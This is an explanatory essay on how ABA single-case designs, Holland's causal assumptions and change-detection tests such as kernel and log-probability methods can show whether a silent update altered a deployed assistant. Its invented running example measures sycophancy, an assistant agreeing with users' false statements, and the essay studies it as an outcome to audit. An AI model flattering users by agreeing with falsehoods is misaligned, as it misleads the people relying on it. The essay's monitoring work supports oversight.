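# Before, during and after: whether ABA monitoring of one deployed AI assistant can show that an update changed its behaviour

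## The three-phase design and the question it is asked

An ABA design is a way of studying what a change does to a single subject. A researcher measures the subject repeatedly before the change (the first A), while it is in force (B) and after it is withdrawn (the second A), then compares the three phases. Psychologists developed the design with individual animals, patients and pupils. It also suits AI assistants, because providers update them while they are in service, often without notice, and sometimes reverse an update. Someone who asked an assistant the same questions every day before, during and after such an update would have an ABA record, even without planning one. It is not obvious what this record proves about the update, because there is only one assistant and nobody outside the company sees everything the company changed.

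The letters in ABA give the order of the phases. The design is different from ABA therapy, which is named after applied behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology where the design is most commonly used.

### What sits behind an assistant's name

An AI assistant is built around a language model, whose weights (billions of numbers set during training) determine how it continues a text. Users reach the model only through other components. The provider puts a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. Classifiers filter requests and answers. A router sends each request to one of several models, tools such as web search bring in outside material, and default settings control, for example, how long the model reasons before it replies.

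*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes by layer. The model layer includes new weights and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. The system layer includes system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and the computing budget for each answer. The surface layer includes differences between the chatbot and the API (the interface developers' programs use to send requests) and the replacement of one model with another mid-session.

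Users can notice a change made outside the model's weights. In the spring of 2026, people complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. Engineers had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour. The system prompt also had a new instruction to keep answers short.

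A model's name does not always show whether the model has changed. A *snapshot* name refers to one fixed model version, while an *alias* is a stable name that the provider can point at new versions. According to *chat-latest*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, snapshots are meant for developers who want consistent behaviour. The name chat-latest, however, points to whichever model ChatGPT is currently using. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company pointed it at a new model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. The entries call chat-latest a "snapshot", although it behaves as an alias. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months. Product names can also stay the same when the model changes. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and in the API without renaming it.

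Even a true snapshot fixes only part of the system. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model's identifier will stay the same for as long as the identifier exists. It makes no such promise about the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities. Anthropic advises customers who see behaviour change under the same identifier to suspect an update to these components first.

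A *silent update* is a change to a deployed assistant that affects its behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. This definition follows Abraham and Bucknall and is narrower than "a change under the same name". For example, on 25 September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took in images. The repair changed behaviour on visual tasks while the names stayed the same, but it was not silent, because the changelog lists the date and the models affected and includes advice to rerun evaluations that involve images. The new models behind chat-latest are a borderline case. Their dates are public, but the entries do not identify the version, so on a strict reading these updates are silent.

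### One subject as its own comparison

Researchers usually test a treatment by giving it to one group and withholding it from another. An observer of a deployed assistant generally has no second group, because the new version has replaced the old one in public use. Single-case research developed in response to the same lack of a comparison group. *Single-Case Design Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010) sets standards for such studies for the What Works Clearinghouse, a US body that reviews research on education. It describes a design in which one case is the unit of both intervention and analysis, the researcher measures the outcome repeatedly in every phase, and the case's own record under other conditions serves as the control. A whole classroom can count as one case, so it is reasonable to treat an assistant with millions of users as one too.

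The approach owes much to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who was already arguing for a science of the individual in 1956, as *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* recounts. Murray Sidman's *Tactics of Scientific Research* (1960) set out the methods that Skinner and others had developed, and according to *Behavioral Measurement as Centerpiece*, it was for years the only book to do so. Sidman's steady-state strategy matters most here. *Single-Subject Research Designs* (Kelemen, Jhangiani, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the researcher waits until the behaviour is fairly consistent from one observation to the next before changing phase, rather than following a fixed schedule, because a change is easier to see against a steady record than a jumpy one.

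Applied behaviour analysts took these methods from the laboratory into schools and hospitals. *Algumas dimensões atuais da análise do comportamento aplicada* (2023), the Portuguese translation of an article by Baer, Wolf and Risley from the first issue of the field's journal in 1968, describes what they call the reversal technique. The experimenter measures a behaviour until it is clearly stable, then introduces the treatment and keeps measuring. If the behaviour changes, the experimenter removes or alters the treatment to see whether the change depends on it. If the change then fades, the experimenter restores the treatment to see whether the change returns.

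Stopping that procedure at different points gives three different designs. An AB study has a baseline and a treatment phase and ends there. Tate, Perdices and colleagues (2016), in *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*, class it as only quasi-experimental, since nothing in it controls for outside events or for changes that time would have brought anyway. An ABA study adds the withdrawal. An ABAB study brings the treatment back a second time, as in a classroom study that Kelemen and colleagues use as their illustration. A pupil called Robbie spent little of his time studying at first, more during the treatment, less when it stopped and most of all when it resumed. (His second baseline stayed somewhat above his first. Real reversals are often incomplete.)

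The importance of the last phase is partly a matter of convention. Kratochwill and colleagues require at least three demonstrations of an effect at three points in time. An ABAB design can meet this requirement because it has three changes of phase, but ABA has only two, and they name it among the designs that fall short. They concede that the number three has no formal basis and reflects professional custom. So an ABA record is weaker than an ABAB record, but the difference is one of degree.

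The standards also require the researcher to decide when and how the conditions change, and a study in which someone else decides does not meet them at all. This requirement is harder for an outside observer of an assistant to meet, because the provider decides when a silent update is released and withdrawn. The provider also has little reason to supply the fourth phase. A therapist ends on B because the treatment helped and the patient should keep it, whereas a company that withdrew an update for making its assistant worse is unlikely to release it again. The record of a withdrawn update therefore normally has three phases.

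### An invented example

This example is made up and describes no real product. An observer wants to know how often an assistant agrees with a user who says something false, a form of what AI researchers call sycophancy. The observer writes 200 test requests, or probes, each containing a false statement, and sends all 200 to the assistant every day. A judge, either a person or another AI model, marks whether each answer agrees with the false statement. After ten days the provider updates the assistant. Ten days later the provider withdraws the update, and the observer keeps sending the probes for another ten days.

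| Phase | Days | Probes sent | Answers that agree | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (A1) | 1–10 | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |
| Update (B) | 11–20 | 2,000 | 420 | 21% |
| Return (A2) | 21–30 | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |

Each day, the assistant agreed with about 24 of the 200 false statements before the update, about 42 while it was live and about 24 afterwards. The update may well have made the assistant more sycophantic, as most people would conclude from these figures, but that conclusion combines several claims that need different evidence.

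### The causal question

Put exactly, the question is this: how would this assistant have scored on these dates had the provider not made the update? Each day *t* has two possible scores. Write Y₁(t) for the rate of agreement with the update live on that day, and Y₀(t) for the rate on the same day without it. The effect of the update during the B phase is then

effect = the average, over days 11 to 20, of Y₁(t) − Y₀(t).

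The record contains Y₁(t) for days 11 to 20, when the update was live, with an average of 21%. It contains no value of Y₀(t) for those days, and more probing would not have produced one, because the public assistant was running the new version. It does contain Y₀(t) for days 1 to 10 and, provided that the update had no lasting effect after it was removed, for days 21 to 30. Both averages are 12%. The case for the design depends entirely on the inference that the average would also have been 12% on days 11 to 20 if the provider had not made the update. If this is correct, the effect is 21 − 12 = 9 percentage points.

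The wording also limits the answer to one assistant on particular dates, as measured by one set of probes. The same update might have a different effect on another model, or on this one a year later. The comparison is with leaving the old version running, so a finding of 9 points is not evidence that the update was worse than another the provider might have shipped.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

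*The assistant's behaviour changed.* This is the most modest of the claims, and it doesn't involve a cause. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), a paper on differences between successive versions of a language model, defines a behavioural shift as a change in a chosen metric that exceeds a threshold ε, which depends on the metric and the application. The invented assistant shifted twice if ε is 5 points and never if ε is 10, so the observer should fix the threshold before seeing the data. The definition applies to single inputs as well as overall scores, and the two can give different results. An assistant that agrees with 24 false statements a day in both A1 and A2 may be agreeing with different ones, in which case its average has returned to baseline but its responses to some individual statements have not. Baer and colleagues also ask whose behaviour changed.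 If the judge became stricter or more lenient on day 11, the figures would change even though the assistant had not.

*The update as shipped changed it.* "As shipped" means everything that changed in the release, whether or not anyone could separate the parts. This claim answers the causal question above. It can be false even when the assistant's behaviour did change. Suppose that the provider, for unrelated reasons, loosened a safety classifier on day 11 and tightened it again on day 21. This coinciding change could produce the 12, 21 and 12 even if the update had no effect. A claim about the whole release is often all that anyone needs, because a company deciding whether to roll back, or a customer deciding whether to complain, does not have to know which part of the release caused the change.

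A plain ABA record cannot show that *a particular part of the update* changed the assistant's behaviour, though this is usually the claim people want to make in the end. If the invented update consisted of new weights and a new system prompt, both would be introduced and withdrawn together. The weights might account for all 9 points, or the prompt might, or the two might have an effect only in combination, and the observer would see 12, 21 and 12 in every case. To test one part, a researcher has to vary it while keeping the rest constant, for instance by running treatment B alone, then B with C added, then B alone again. Kratochwill and colleagues list this sequence among the more complex phase designs.

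Claude Code is a real example. Anthropic released the prompt line about short answers on 16 April 2026, the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. A user who moved to the new model that day got both changes at once and could not have told their effects apart. Anthropic's engineers could, because they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and reran a broad set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. On 20 April the company removed the line and kept the model. That user therefore had the old model, then the new model with the line, then the new model without it. The last step is close to a test of the prompt line alone, provided nothing else important changed in the 20 April release. But it did not restore the original baseline, so the effect of the new model was not tested a second time.

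## How a return to baseline supports a causal claim

John Stuart Mill described the reasoning behind the design in 1843 and called it the method of difference. If a phenomenon occurs in one instance and not in another, and the two have "every circumstance in common save one", then that circumstance is the cause of the phenomenon, an indispensable part of its cause, or its effect. In the invented example, the two instances are the assistant on day 10 and the assistant on day 11. If the observer knows that the provider released the update between them and that nothing else relevant changed, the rise from 12% to 21% is enough to show, without a return phase, that the update as shipped made the assistant agree more often with false statements. The rise cannot have caused the release, because the release came first.

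An outside observer rarely knows that nothing else changed, but the return phase tests this assumption. If some other event had raised the rate on day 11 and stayed in force, the rate would have remained at 21% after the update was withdrawn on day 21. The fall to 12% is evidence against every lasting change of this kind, including those the observer has never thought of. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* gives the example of a programme to help people stop smoking that happens to start when the price of cigarettes goes up. If people smoke less, either could be the reason. But if the programme ends while the price stays high, and people go back to smoking as much as before, the price is a poor explanation.

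With A1 and B alone, the observer has to assume that no other relevant change began around day 11. With A2 as well, the observer only has to assume that no such change both began around day 11 and ended around day 21.

### Holland's two conditions

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives a more exact version of the argument. It also defines an effect as the difference between a unit's response under a treatment (Y₁) and its response under a control condition (Y₀), here the old version. Nobody can observe both responses at once, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One solution is to assign many units to the two conditions at random and compare the averages. Someone with a single assistant can't do this, except by randomly assigning the versions to different times or requests (random switching). The alternative, which Holland calls the scientific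 solution, is to assume that the unit would have responded in the same way at another time.

For one unit measured under the control condition and then under the treatment, Holland names two assumptions that together make the comparison valid. *Temporal stability* means that the response under the control condition does not depend on when the researcher measures it. For the assistant, apart from random variation between answers,

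Y₀(s) = Y₀(t) for any two days *s* and *t* in the study.

*Causal transience* means that the control condition, and the act of measuring under it, do not alter the unit enough to affect its later response to the treatment. To write this down, the notation has to include the past. Let Y₁(t | h) be the score on day *t* with the update live, given a history *h* of earlier versions and tests. Causal transience then requires that

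Y₁(t | ten days of probing the old version) = Y₁(t | no earlier probing).

Holland's conditions cover the step from A to B. The step back to A needs a matching condition, because the observer wants to use days 21 to 30 as further evidence about the old version:

Y₀(t | update live on days 11–20) = Y₀(t | update never live).

If this last equation fails, there is *carryover*, an effect of the update phase that persists after the provider withdraws the update. If all three equations hold, the averages for A1 and A2 both equal the missing average of Y₀ over days 11 to 20, as assumed in the calculation of 9 points.

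Holland's example is a light switch. Most people who flick a switch and see the light come on believe it would have stayed off if they had left the switch alone. They are assuming temporal stability and causal transience without noticing. They would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself beforehand. A long, steady baseline in an ABA study plays the same role as the light staying off until someone touched the switch.

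Holland also stresses that a scientist can make such assumptions convincing but can never be certain of them. The return phase partly checks them. If the conditions hold, A1 and A2 should agree, and in the invented record they do. But this agreement doesn't prove that the conditions hold, because other things could produce it. For example, if carryover added 4 points to A2 while an unrelated downward drift took 4 points away, the average would also be 12%. For days 11 to 20 themselves, the observer can only interpolate from the days before and after.

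### Threats that a fixed model escapes

The methods literature lists "threats to internal validity", ways that something other than the treatment could produce the observed pattern. Researchers drew up these lists for people, who grow up, learn from tests and remember how others treated them. Some of the threats are much weaker for an AI model, though how much weaker depends on what the observer measures. In one arrangement, the observer sends a probe set to the assistant in fresh sessions, with no saved memory of earlier conversations, and the provider keeps the version fixed within each phase. In the other, the observer scores live traffic, the conversations that real users have with the assistant.

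*Maturation* is change that comes with time. Kratochwill and colleagues mention participants getting older or learning new skills. A model with fixed weights does neither between requests, but its answers can still drift if the system prompt includes the date or if the assistant searches the web, whose contents change. An ABA study with phases of equal length can correct for steady drift. Suppose the old version's rate would have climbed by half a point a day, averaging 12% in A1, 17% in B and 22% in A2, and the update added 9 points, so the observed rate in B was 26%. Subtracting A1 alone gives an effect of 14 points, which is too high. Subtracting the average of A1 and A2, which is 17%, gives the correct 9. This correction works only if the drift is linear, and it requires A2, which an AB record lacks.

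*Testing* is a threat when taking a test changes later results on the same test, as when pupils improve at an exercise by repeating it. A fixed model doesn't learn from the probes, and a fresh session starts without the earlier ones. If the provider trains on the probes, the result is a new version, which an observer should treat as another change to the system.

Carryover is also unlikely in this arrangement. Much of the caution about withdrawal designs in psychology and education arises because people cannot simply unlearn things. A patient may still be affected by therapy after it ends, but a provider who restores the old weights, system prompt and settings has restored the old assistant, whatever ran in between. This advantage depends on the provider restoring the old version exactly, which an outsider usually has to take on trust.

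Holding the model fixed does not remove the remaining threats. *Instrument change* is a change in the method of measurement during the study, for example when the judge is an AI model and its provider updates it. *Regression to the mean* is the tendency of an extreme score to be followed by a less extreme one, because extreme scores are usually due partly to luck. It affects language models too, since they normally choose their words partly at random. Suppose the observer selects the 42 probes on which the updated assistant agreed on day 15 and sends only those on day 21. If every probe has the same 21% chance of producing agreement, about 9 of the 42 will produce it again, even if the provider has not withdrawn the update. The apparent fall from 100% to 21% comes entirely from how the observer chose the probes. Sending the whole set every day avoids this, and Kratochwill and colleagues consider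 regression easy to spot in a study with repeated measurements in every phase.

A fixed model doesn't protect against a coinciding change either. Kratochwill and colleagues call this threat "history" and consider it typically the most important one for any series of measurements over time. They single out ABA designs as vulnerable because a critic needs to find only one plausible event at about the time of the treatment. This slightly overstates the problem, since the event must also have stopped at about the time the treatment was withdrawn. But a temporary event can easily start and stop at the right times, as could have happened when the provider loosened the classifier and then retightened it.

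### Threats that return with live traffic

Many assistants can save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. If the updated assistant records the user's mistaken beliefs in these notes, the restored old version may read them and go on agreeing. Suppose half of all conversations come from users with saved memory, and the rate of agreement in A2 is 18% for them and back at 12% for everyone else. The overall rate in A2 is then 15%, so the estimated effect is 9 points when B is compared with A1 but 6 when B is compared with A2, even though the provider has restored the old version perfectly. Memory can also reintroduce the testing threat for an observer who sends probes from an ordinary account, because after ten days the account's notes might record that the user makes 200 false statements a day.

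Users also adapt. Some who find the updated assistant too agreeable will start adding "be critical" to their requests and may keep doing so after the rollback, which could push the rate in A2 below 12%. Others will stop using the assistant. Kratochwill and colleagues warn about selective dropout when the single case is a group, such as a class that loses some of its pupils partway through, and an assistant's users are such a group. If the people who dislike flattery leave during the update phase, those who remain for A2 may ask different questions from the users in A1.

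Probes are cleaner than live traffic because they leave out the users, but for some purposes the effect on users is the important one. If an update teaches people to expect agreement, it may change their requests for months afterwards, and a fresh session cannot show this. Probes measure how the assistant responds to a fixed set of requests, so carryover is only a minor worry when using them. When the aim is to measure the update's wider effects, including those on users, carryover is part of what the observer is trying to measure.

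### The chance of a double coincidence

Coinciding changes are the main threat in either arrangement, and some made-up figures give an idea of how much the return phase helps. Suppose that unrelated changes large enough to matter arrive at random, once in 30 days on average. The chance that at least one starts within a given two-day window around the release is

1 − e^(−2/30) ≈ 0.0645,

or about one in sixteen. An observer who has only A1 and B must accept this risk.

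To imitate the whole ABA record, the unrelated change must also go into reverse in the two days around the withdrawal. If the reversal is an independent event with the same probability, the joint chance is

0.0645 × 0.0645 ≈ 0.004,

or about one in 240. Even this is generous to coincidence, because the reversal would also have to be about the right size and in the right direction.

The weak point is independence. A provider that withdraws an update in a hurry may restore the whole system to an earlier state, taking out unrelated changes along with the update. If 40% of rollbacks also undo the unrelated change, the chance of a match from this route is

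0.0645 × 0.4 ≈ 0.026,

about six times as high. Adding the independent reversals that could happen after the other 60% of rollbacks brings it to 0.028.

None of these figures is the probability that the update had no effect, which also depends on how often updates have effects of this size. If a fraction *p* of updates would produce the pattern, and coincidence produces it with probability *q* when the update does nothing, the probability that the update is responsible is p / (p + (1 − p)q).

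| Record | Chance of a coincidental match (*q*) | Update responsible, if 1 in 2 has such an effect | Update responsible, if 1 in 20 has such an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB only | 0.0645 | 94% | 45% |
| ABA, independent reversal | 0.004 | over 99% | 93% |
| ABA, 40% of rollbacks undo both | 0.028 | 97% | 65% |

The return phase adds little when such effects are common, because the observer already had good reason to suspect the update. When they are rare, it raises the probability that the update was responsible from slightly below one half to 93%, but only to 65% if rollbacks often reverse other changes too. So an observer who wants to strengthen an ABA record should first find out what else the provider reversed.

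0.0645 may also be too low, because companies often release several things at once. For example, Anthropic released its prompt line about short answers on the same day as Claude Opus 4.7. If one update in three came out with a separate change, and 40% of rollbacks undid both, the chance of a match would be about 0.13.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If two changes belong to the same release, both are part of the update, so a claim about the whole release still holds. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022) takes a similar view of education research. In the current edition of its handbook, version 5.0, it no longer treats a bundle of interventions as a confounding factor when reviewing an individual study, because such a study can validly estimate the effect of the package. The danger is a change that the provider released separately but reversed in the same rollback.

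### Why reviewers ask for three demonstrations

*The benefits of single-subject research designs and multi-methodological approaches for neuroscience research* explains that other changes may coincide with a single switch of condition, so researchers apply the same manipulation several times within one individual. With the figures above, the chance that independent events match all three changes of phase in an ABAB study is 0.0645³, or roughly 0.0003. If the unrelated change instead has a 40% chance of coming or going with the update at each later switch, the chance of matching all three is 0.0645 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.01. The fourth phase helps in both cases, though much less when the coincidences are not independent.

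The current What Works Clearinghouse handbook keeps the 2010 rule of three demonstrations and still bases the number on professional convention. The arithmetic shows why more switches are better, but not why three should be enough. Two might be enough in a laboratory where almost nothing else changes, while many more might be necessary for a product that its engineers alter every day.

Under the 2022 edition, reviewers must still fail a reversal study with fewer than four phases. The 2010 version allowed a study without three demonstrations to pass in unusual circumstances, if the lead reviewer argued for it and at least two others agreed. The 2022 edition also requires more data for the top rating. The first baseline must now contain six measurements instead of five, and each later phase must contain five. Three measurements are enough for a phase if they are all identical.

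The invented study has plenty of data, with ten days in each phase, but fails because it has no fourth phase. Under the 2010 rules, reviewers would have put it in the category "No Evidence" if they had got as far as rating its results. That label means only that a study has fewer demonstrations than the rules require. An ABA record can still be informative, and someone deciding whether to trust an assistant can reasonably give weight to evidence that a government clearinghouse would leave out of its reviews.

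### How often the first result holds up

Lanovaz, Turgeon and colleagues (2019), in *Using Single-Case Designs in Practical Settings*, examined how often researchers would go wrong by stopping an ABAB study after its first A and B phases. In their first experiment, they took 501 ABAB graphs from theses and dissertations and compared the conclusion from those two phases with the results of the later reversals. The later phases replicated the initial effect at least once in approximately 85% of cases. In their second experiment, they calculated three measures of effect size for the same data and found that larger initial effects may be more likely to replicate. They suggest, in what they call a "rather controversial proposition", that researchers might set a threshold of effect size above which a replication is unnecessary, but they want more research before anyone changes practice.

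The 85% figure is encouraging for AB records and more so for ABA records, which already include one reversal. But "at least once" is a lenient test, because an ABAB graph offers two later chances to see the effect, when the treatment stops and when it starts again. The share of effects that disappeared at the first withdrawal, the step an ABA study contains, may be lower. The other 15% were not necessarily false alarms, because the effect of a treatment that taught someone a lasting skill would also fail to reverse.

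Another objection is that the graphs available to collect are not a fair sample of the studies people start. Journals prefer clear effects, and authors may leave out cases that did not work. An abstract on the website Behaviorist Book Club raises publication bias and case-selection bias as problems for related research, which uses published data to study how often methods of reading single-case graphs give false positives. Lanovaz and colleagues used theses and dissertations, which do not have to get past a journal's editors. This reduced the problem but could not remove it, because a student who sees no change after introducing a treatment has little reason to go through a withdrawal and a second treatment phase, and may try something else. Completed ABAB graphs therefore probably contain a higher proportion of treatments that worked than a sample of everything students tried would.

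A more basic difficulty for assistants is that the graphs come from studies of treatments chosen because someone expected them to help with a particular behaviour. A software update can contain dozens of changes, most of them aimed at something other than the behaviour the observer is tracking. In the terms of the table above, *p* was probably high for the treatments, and nobody knows what it is for updates. A large effect also helps rule out noise more than it helps rule out coinciding changes. A rise of 9 points over ten steady days is unlikely to be chance, but a loosened classifier could produce it as easily as new weights could.

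### Controlling the withdrawal and watching it

Mill thought that observation without experiment could show which events follow or accompany one another but could not prove causation. He wanted the investigator to prove it by bringing about the supposed cause and thereby producing the effect. The What Works Clearinghouse applies a similar idea when it requires the researcher to decide when conditions change, because control over the timing is a large part of what makes such a study an experiment.

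Engineers at the provider can set the date of a withdrawal in advance, for reasons unconnected with the assistant's recent behaviour. They can remove the update while leaving everything else in place, then restore it a week later to obtain the fourth phase. By doing so, they arrange for nothing else to start and stop with the update, rather than just assuming it. They can also pick the dates at random, which makes a coincidence with outside events even less likely.

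The provider withdraws an update for its own reasons, and one of them may be the behaviour that the outsider is measuring. The withdrawal would then fit Mill's third possibility, that the circumstance is an effect of the phenomenon. Suppose the rate of agreement rises for a temporary reason, such as a news story that has users repeating a popular myth. Complaints grow, the provider blames its latest update and withdraws it, and the story fades. The rate falls soon after the rollback, but the rise caused the rollback and would have ended without it. This example is a problem mainly for measurements of live traffic, since a fixed probe set's questions do not follow the news. Regression to the mean can mislead in the same way when a provider acts on its own noisy measurements, because a withdrawal prompted by an unusually bad day will usually be followed by a better one.

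A provider can control the withdrawal of an update and still learn little from it, as when engineers roll back an entire system at night along with three other repairs. But the engineers know what they changed and can repeat the test later under better conditions. An outsider can sometimes run a controlled test too. If the provider offers both the old and the new model as snapshots through its API, the outsider can switch between them at will and complete an ABAB sequence in an afternoon. This is a proper experiment on the two models as the API serves them, but it doesn't cover the system prompt, routing and other components of the public assistant. It therefore supports a claim about part of the update and leaves open whether the release as a whole behaved in the same way.

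An outsider without such access can still investigate. Kratochwill and colleagues allow that a researcher working from past records can examine the circumstances of a treatment and argue that it is a more plausible cause than the alternatives. For an update, this means checking what else changed on the same dates and whether the provider reversed those changes too.

### When the behaviour does not return

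If the rate in A2 had stayed at 21%, or had fallen only to 15%, at least one of these assumptions would have been false: that the update was the only relevant change, that its effect ended when it was removed, that the provider restored the old version completely, and that the judge scored the answers in the same way throughout. We could not tell which from the rate alone, so we could not safely conclude from 21% that the update had no effect, or from 15% that its effect was smaller than it looked.

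The What Works Clearinghouse is similarly cautious about treatments that teach people something, because their behaviour may not fully return to baseline, and a comparison with the later baseline then understates the effect. Reviewers can still accept such a study as evidence that the treatment works, but they cannot give it the highest rating. Where carryover is likely, the Clearinghouse tells them to judge its plausibility from the nature of the treatment and the design of the study, not from the study's data. This is sensible, because scores of 12 before, 21 during and 15 after look the same whether carryover or another change caused the extra 3 points. For treatments with permanent effects, Kratochwill and colleagues recommend introducing the treatment to several cases at different times instead of withdrawing it.

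If the rate stays at 21% after the rollback, the likely explanations depend on the system. With a fixed model and fresh sessions, there is almost no way for the update's effects to carry over, so the high rate points to a lasting change that coincided with the update, an incomplete rollback or a judge that has become stricter. With live traffic, saved memory and users' new habits are also plausible explanations, and the observer can test for them. If the restored assistant agrees with 12% of the false statements sent from new accounts with memory switched off, and with 18% of the same statements sent from accounts that people used during the update, the saved notes probably explain the difference. If both kinds of account score 15%, the notes are not the reason, and the observer should look for another change. Users' habits tend to wear off, so an excess that shrinks day by day after the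 rollback suggests carryover, while one that holds steady for weeks is more likely to come from a change that the provider never reversed.

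## Checking that the update was the only change

Using an ABA record to attribute a change in behaviour to the update assumes that nothing else relevant changed and that the provider completely restored the old version. Both assumptions need evidence. The provider can check them against its own records, but an outsider has only the provider's public documents and the assistant's answers.

### What a provider can check

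Engineers can compare the system's configuration on three dates, such as days 10, 15 and 25 of the invented example. The comparison should cover the weights, system prompt, classifiers and their thresholds, routing rules, tools, sampling settings, hardware and serving software (the programs that run the model). If days 10 and 25 match on every item, and day 15 differs from them only on items that belong to the release, then the update was the only change to the listed items across those dates. The engineers also need the log for the days in between, because comparing the three dates would miss a change made on day 13 and reversed on day 14.

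A log of approved releases can omit other changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of the assistant Grok with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A log can also omit faults that nobody has noticed, such as the overlapping faults in Claude that went undetected for weeks in 2025.

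### What the public documents show

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how much providers disclose. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety evaluations and the models in service. Nine companies that serve their own models scored a mean of 16.4 points out of 37 (44.4%), with scores from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Abraham and Bucknall separately scored seven hosts, companies that serve other developers' models, on four criteria. Six hosts met three criteria and Fireworks AI met two.

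Some of the individual answers matter more to an ABA study than the totals. All nine providers have version identifiers in their APIs and eight keep a changelog, but only two publish which snapshot each alias currently points to. Seven also run a chatbot, but none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog. No provider lets an outsider trace a served answer to the version it evaluated for safety. The API returns a model name supplied by the provider, but outsiders cannot check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind that name are the ones in the evaluation.

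One person did the scoring, although a co-author later audited the evidence. A zero means that the researchers found nothing public, and the provider may still keep excellent internal records. The scorecard also does not measure how often systems change, and a secretive provider might rarely change its model. The scores do show that an empty changelog is weak evidence that nothing changed.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses the term *version drift* for when a provider changes how it delivers a model but not the model itself. Even a complete map of aliases would not show such a change.

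The host Replicate gives each deployment a content hash, a code computed from its files, so altered files produce a different code. An observer who records the same hash in A1 and A2 has good evidence that the files are identical, assuming Replicate reports the hash honestly. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company in their sample.

### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

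If the documents don't show whether anything else changed, an observer can send the same requests on two days and compare the answers. Let *P* be the distribution of answers on the first day, meaning the probability of each possible answer to each request, and let *Q* be the distribution on the second. If the system has not changed, *P* = *Q*. The two sets of answers will differ somewhat even then, so the observer needs a statistic that measures how different they are and a way to know how large that statistic gets by chance.

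A permutation test provides the second of these. The observer pools the answers from both days, shuffles them into two groups of the original sizes, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the observer rejects *P* = *Q* at the 5% level. The observer needs no theory of how the model produces its answers.

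Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the problem this way for language models. They had companies that host open models in mind, but they note that *P* can equally come from the same API at an earlier time, which is the ABA case. Their statistic rests on a kernel, a function that scores how alike two answers are. The one that worked best, related to the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of one). Scaled so that identical answers score 1, the distance is

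D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E denotes an average, *y* and *y′* are answers to one request on the first day, and *z* and *z′* are answers to it on the second. Suppose that two answers from the same day agree at 40% of positions on average, and two answers from different days at only 28%. Then D = 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.24. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about 0.40 and D would be about zero.

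In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten 50-token answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. The test's median power, its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker against fp16, a mild reduction in numerical precision. They then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

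The 77.4% is a median over several kinds of change, so it may not hold for any particular one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on smaller models that had been quantized. Its power stayed below 20% and was often close to the 5% expected by chance.

### Tracking log-probabilities

An answer shows only which token the model picked. Some APIs also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them), which contain far more information per request. These values fluctuate with the server's load and the chip that handles the request, so Chauvin and colleagues treat each one as a noisy measurement and compare averages.

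Their method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The observer repeats this *N* times on each occasion and averages the log-probability of every candidate token. The statistic is

S = the average, over all candidate tokens, of |mean before − mean after|,

and a permutation test turns it into a p-value. If there were only two candidates, with means of −0.5 and −1.5 before and −0.8 and −1.4 after, S would be (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. The letter "x" has nothing to do with whatever the provider changed. The method works because most changes to a model affect all of its weights, and so shift its probabilities a little on almost any input.

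To measure sensitivity, the researchers built a benchmark, TinyChange, which makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies are fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) for between 1 and 512 steps, and others have weights deleted or random noise added. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open models and scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher statistic to a changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The kernel test scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $146 with the kernel test.

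The weakness is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

### Inputs on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gets similar sensitivity from the text alone. It depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Near zero, a model nearly always picks its top-rated token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, which the researchers call *border inputs*, two tokens are practically tied and either may come out.

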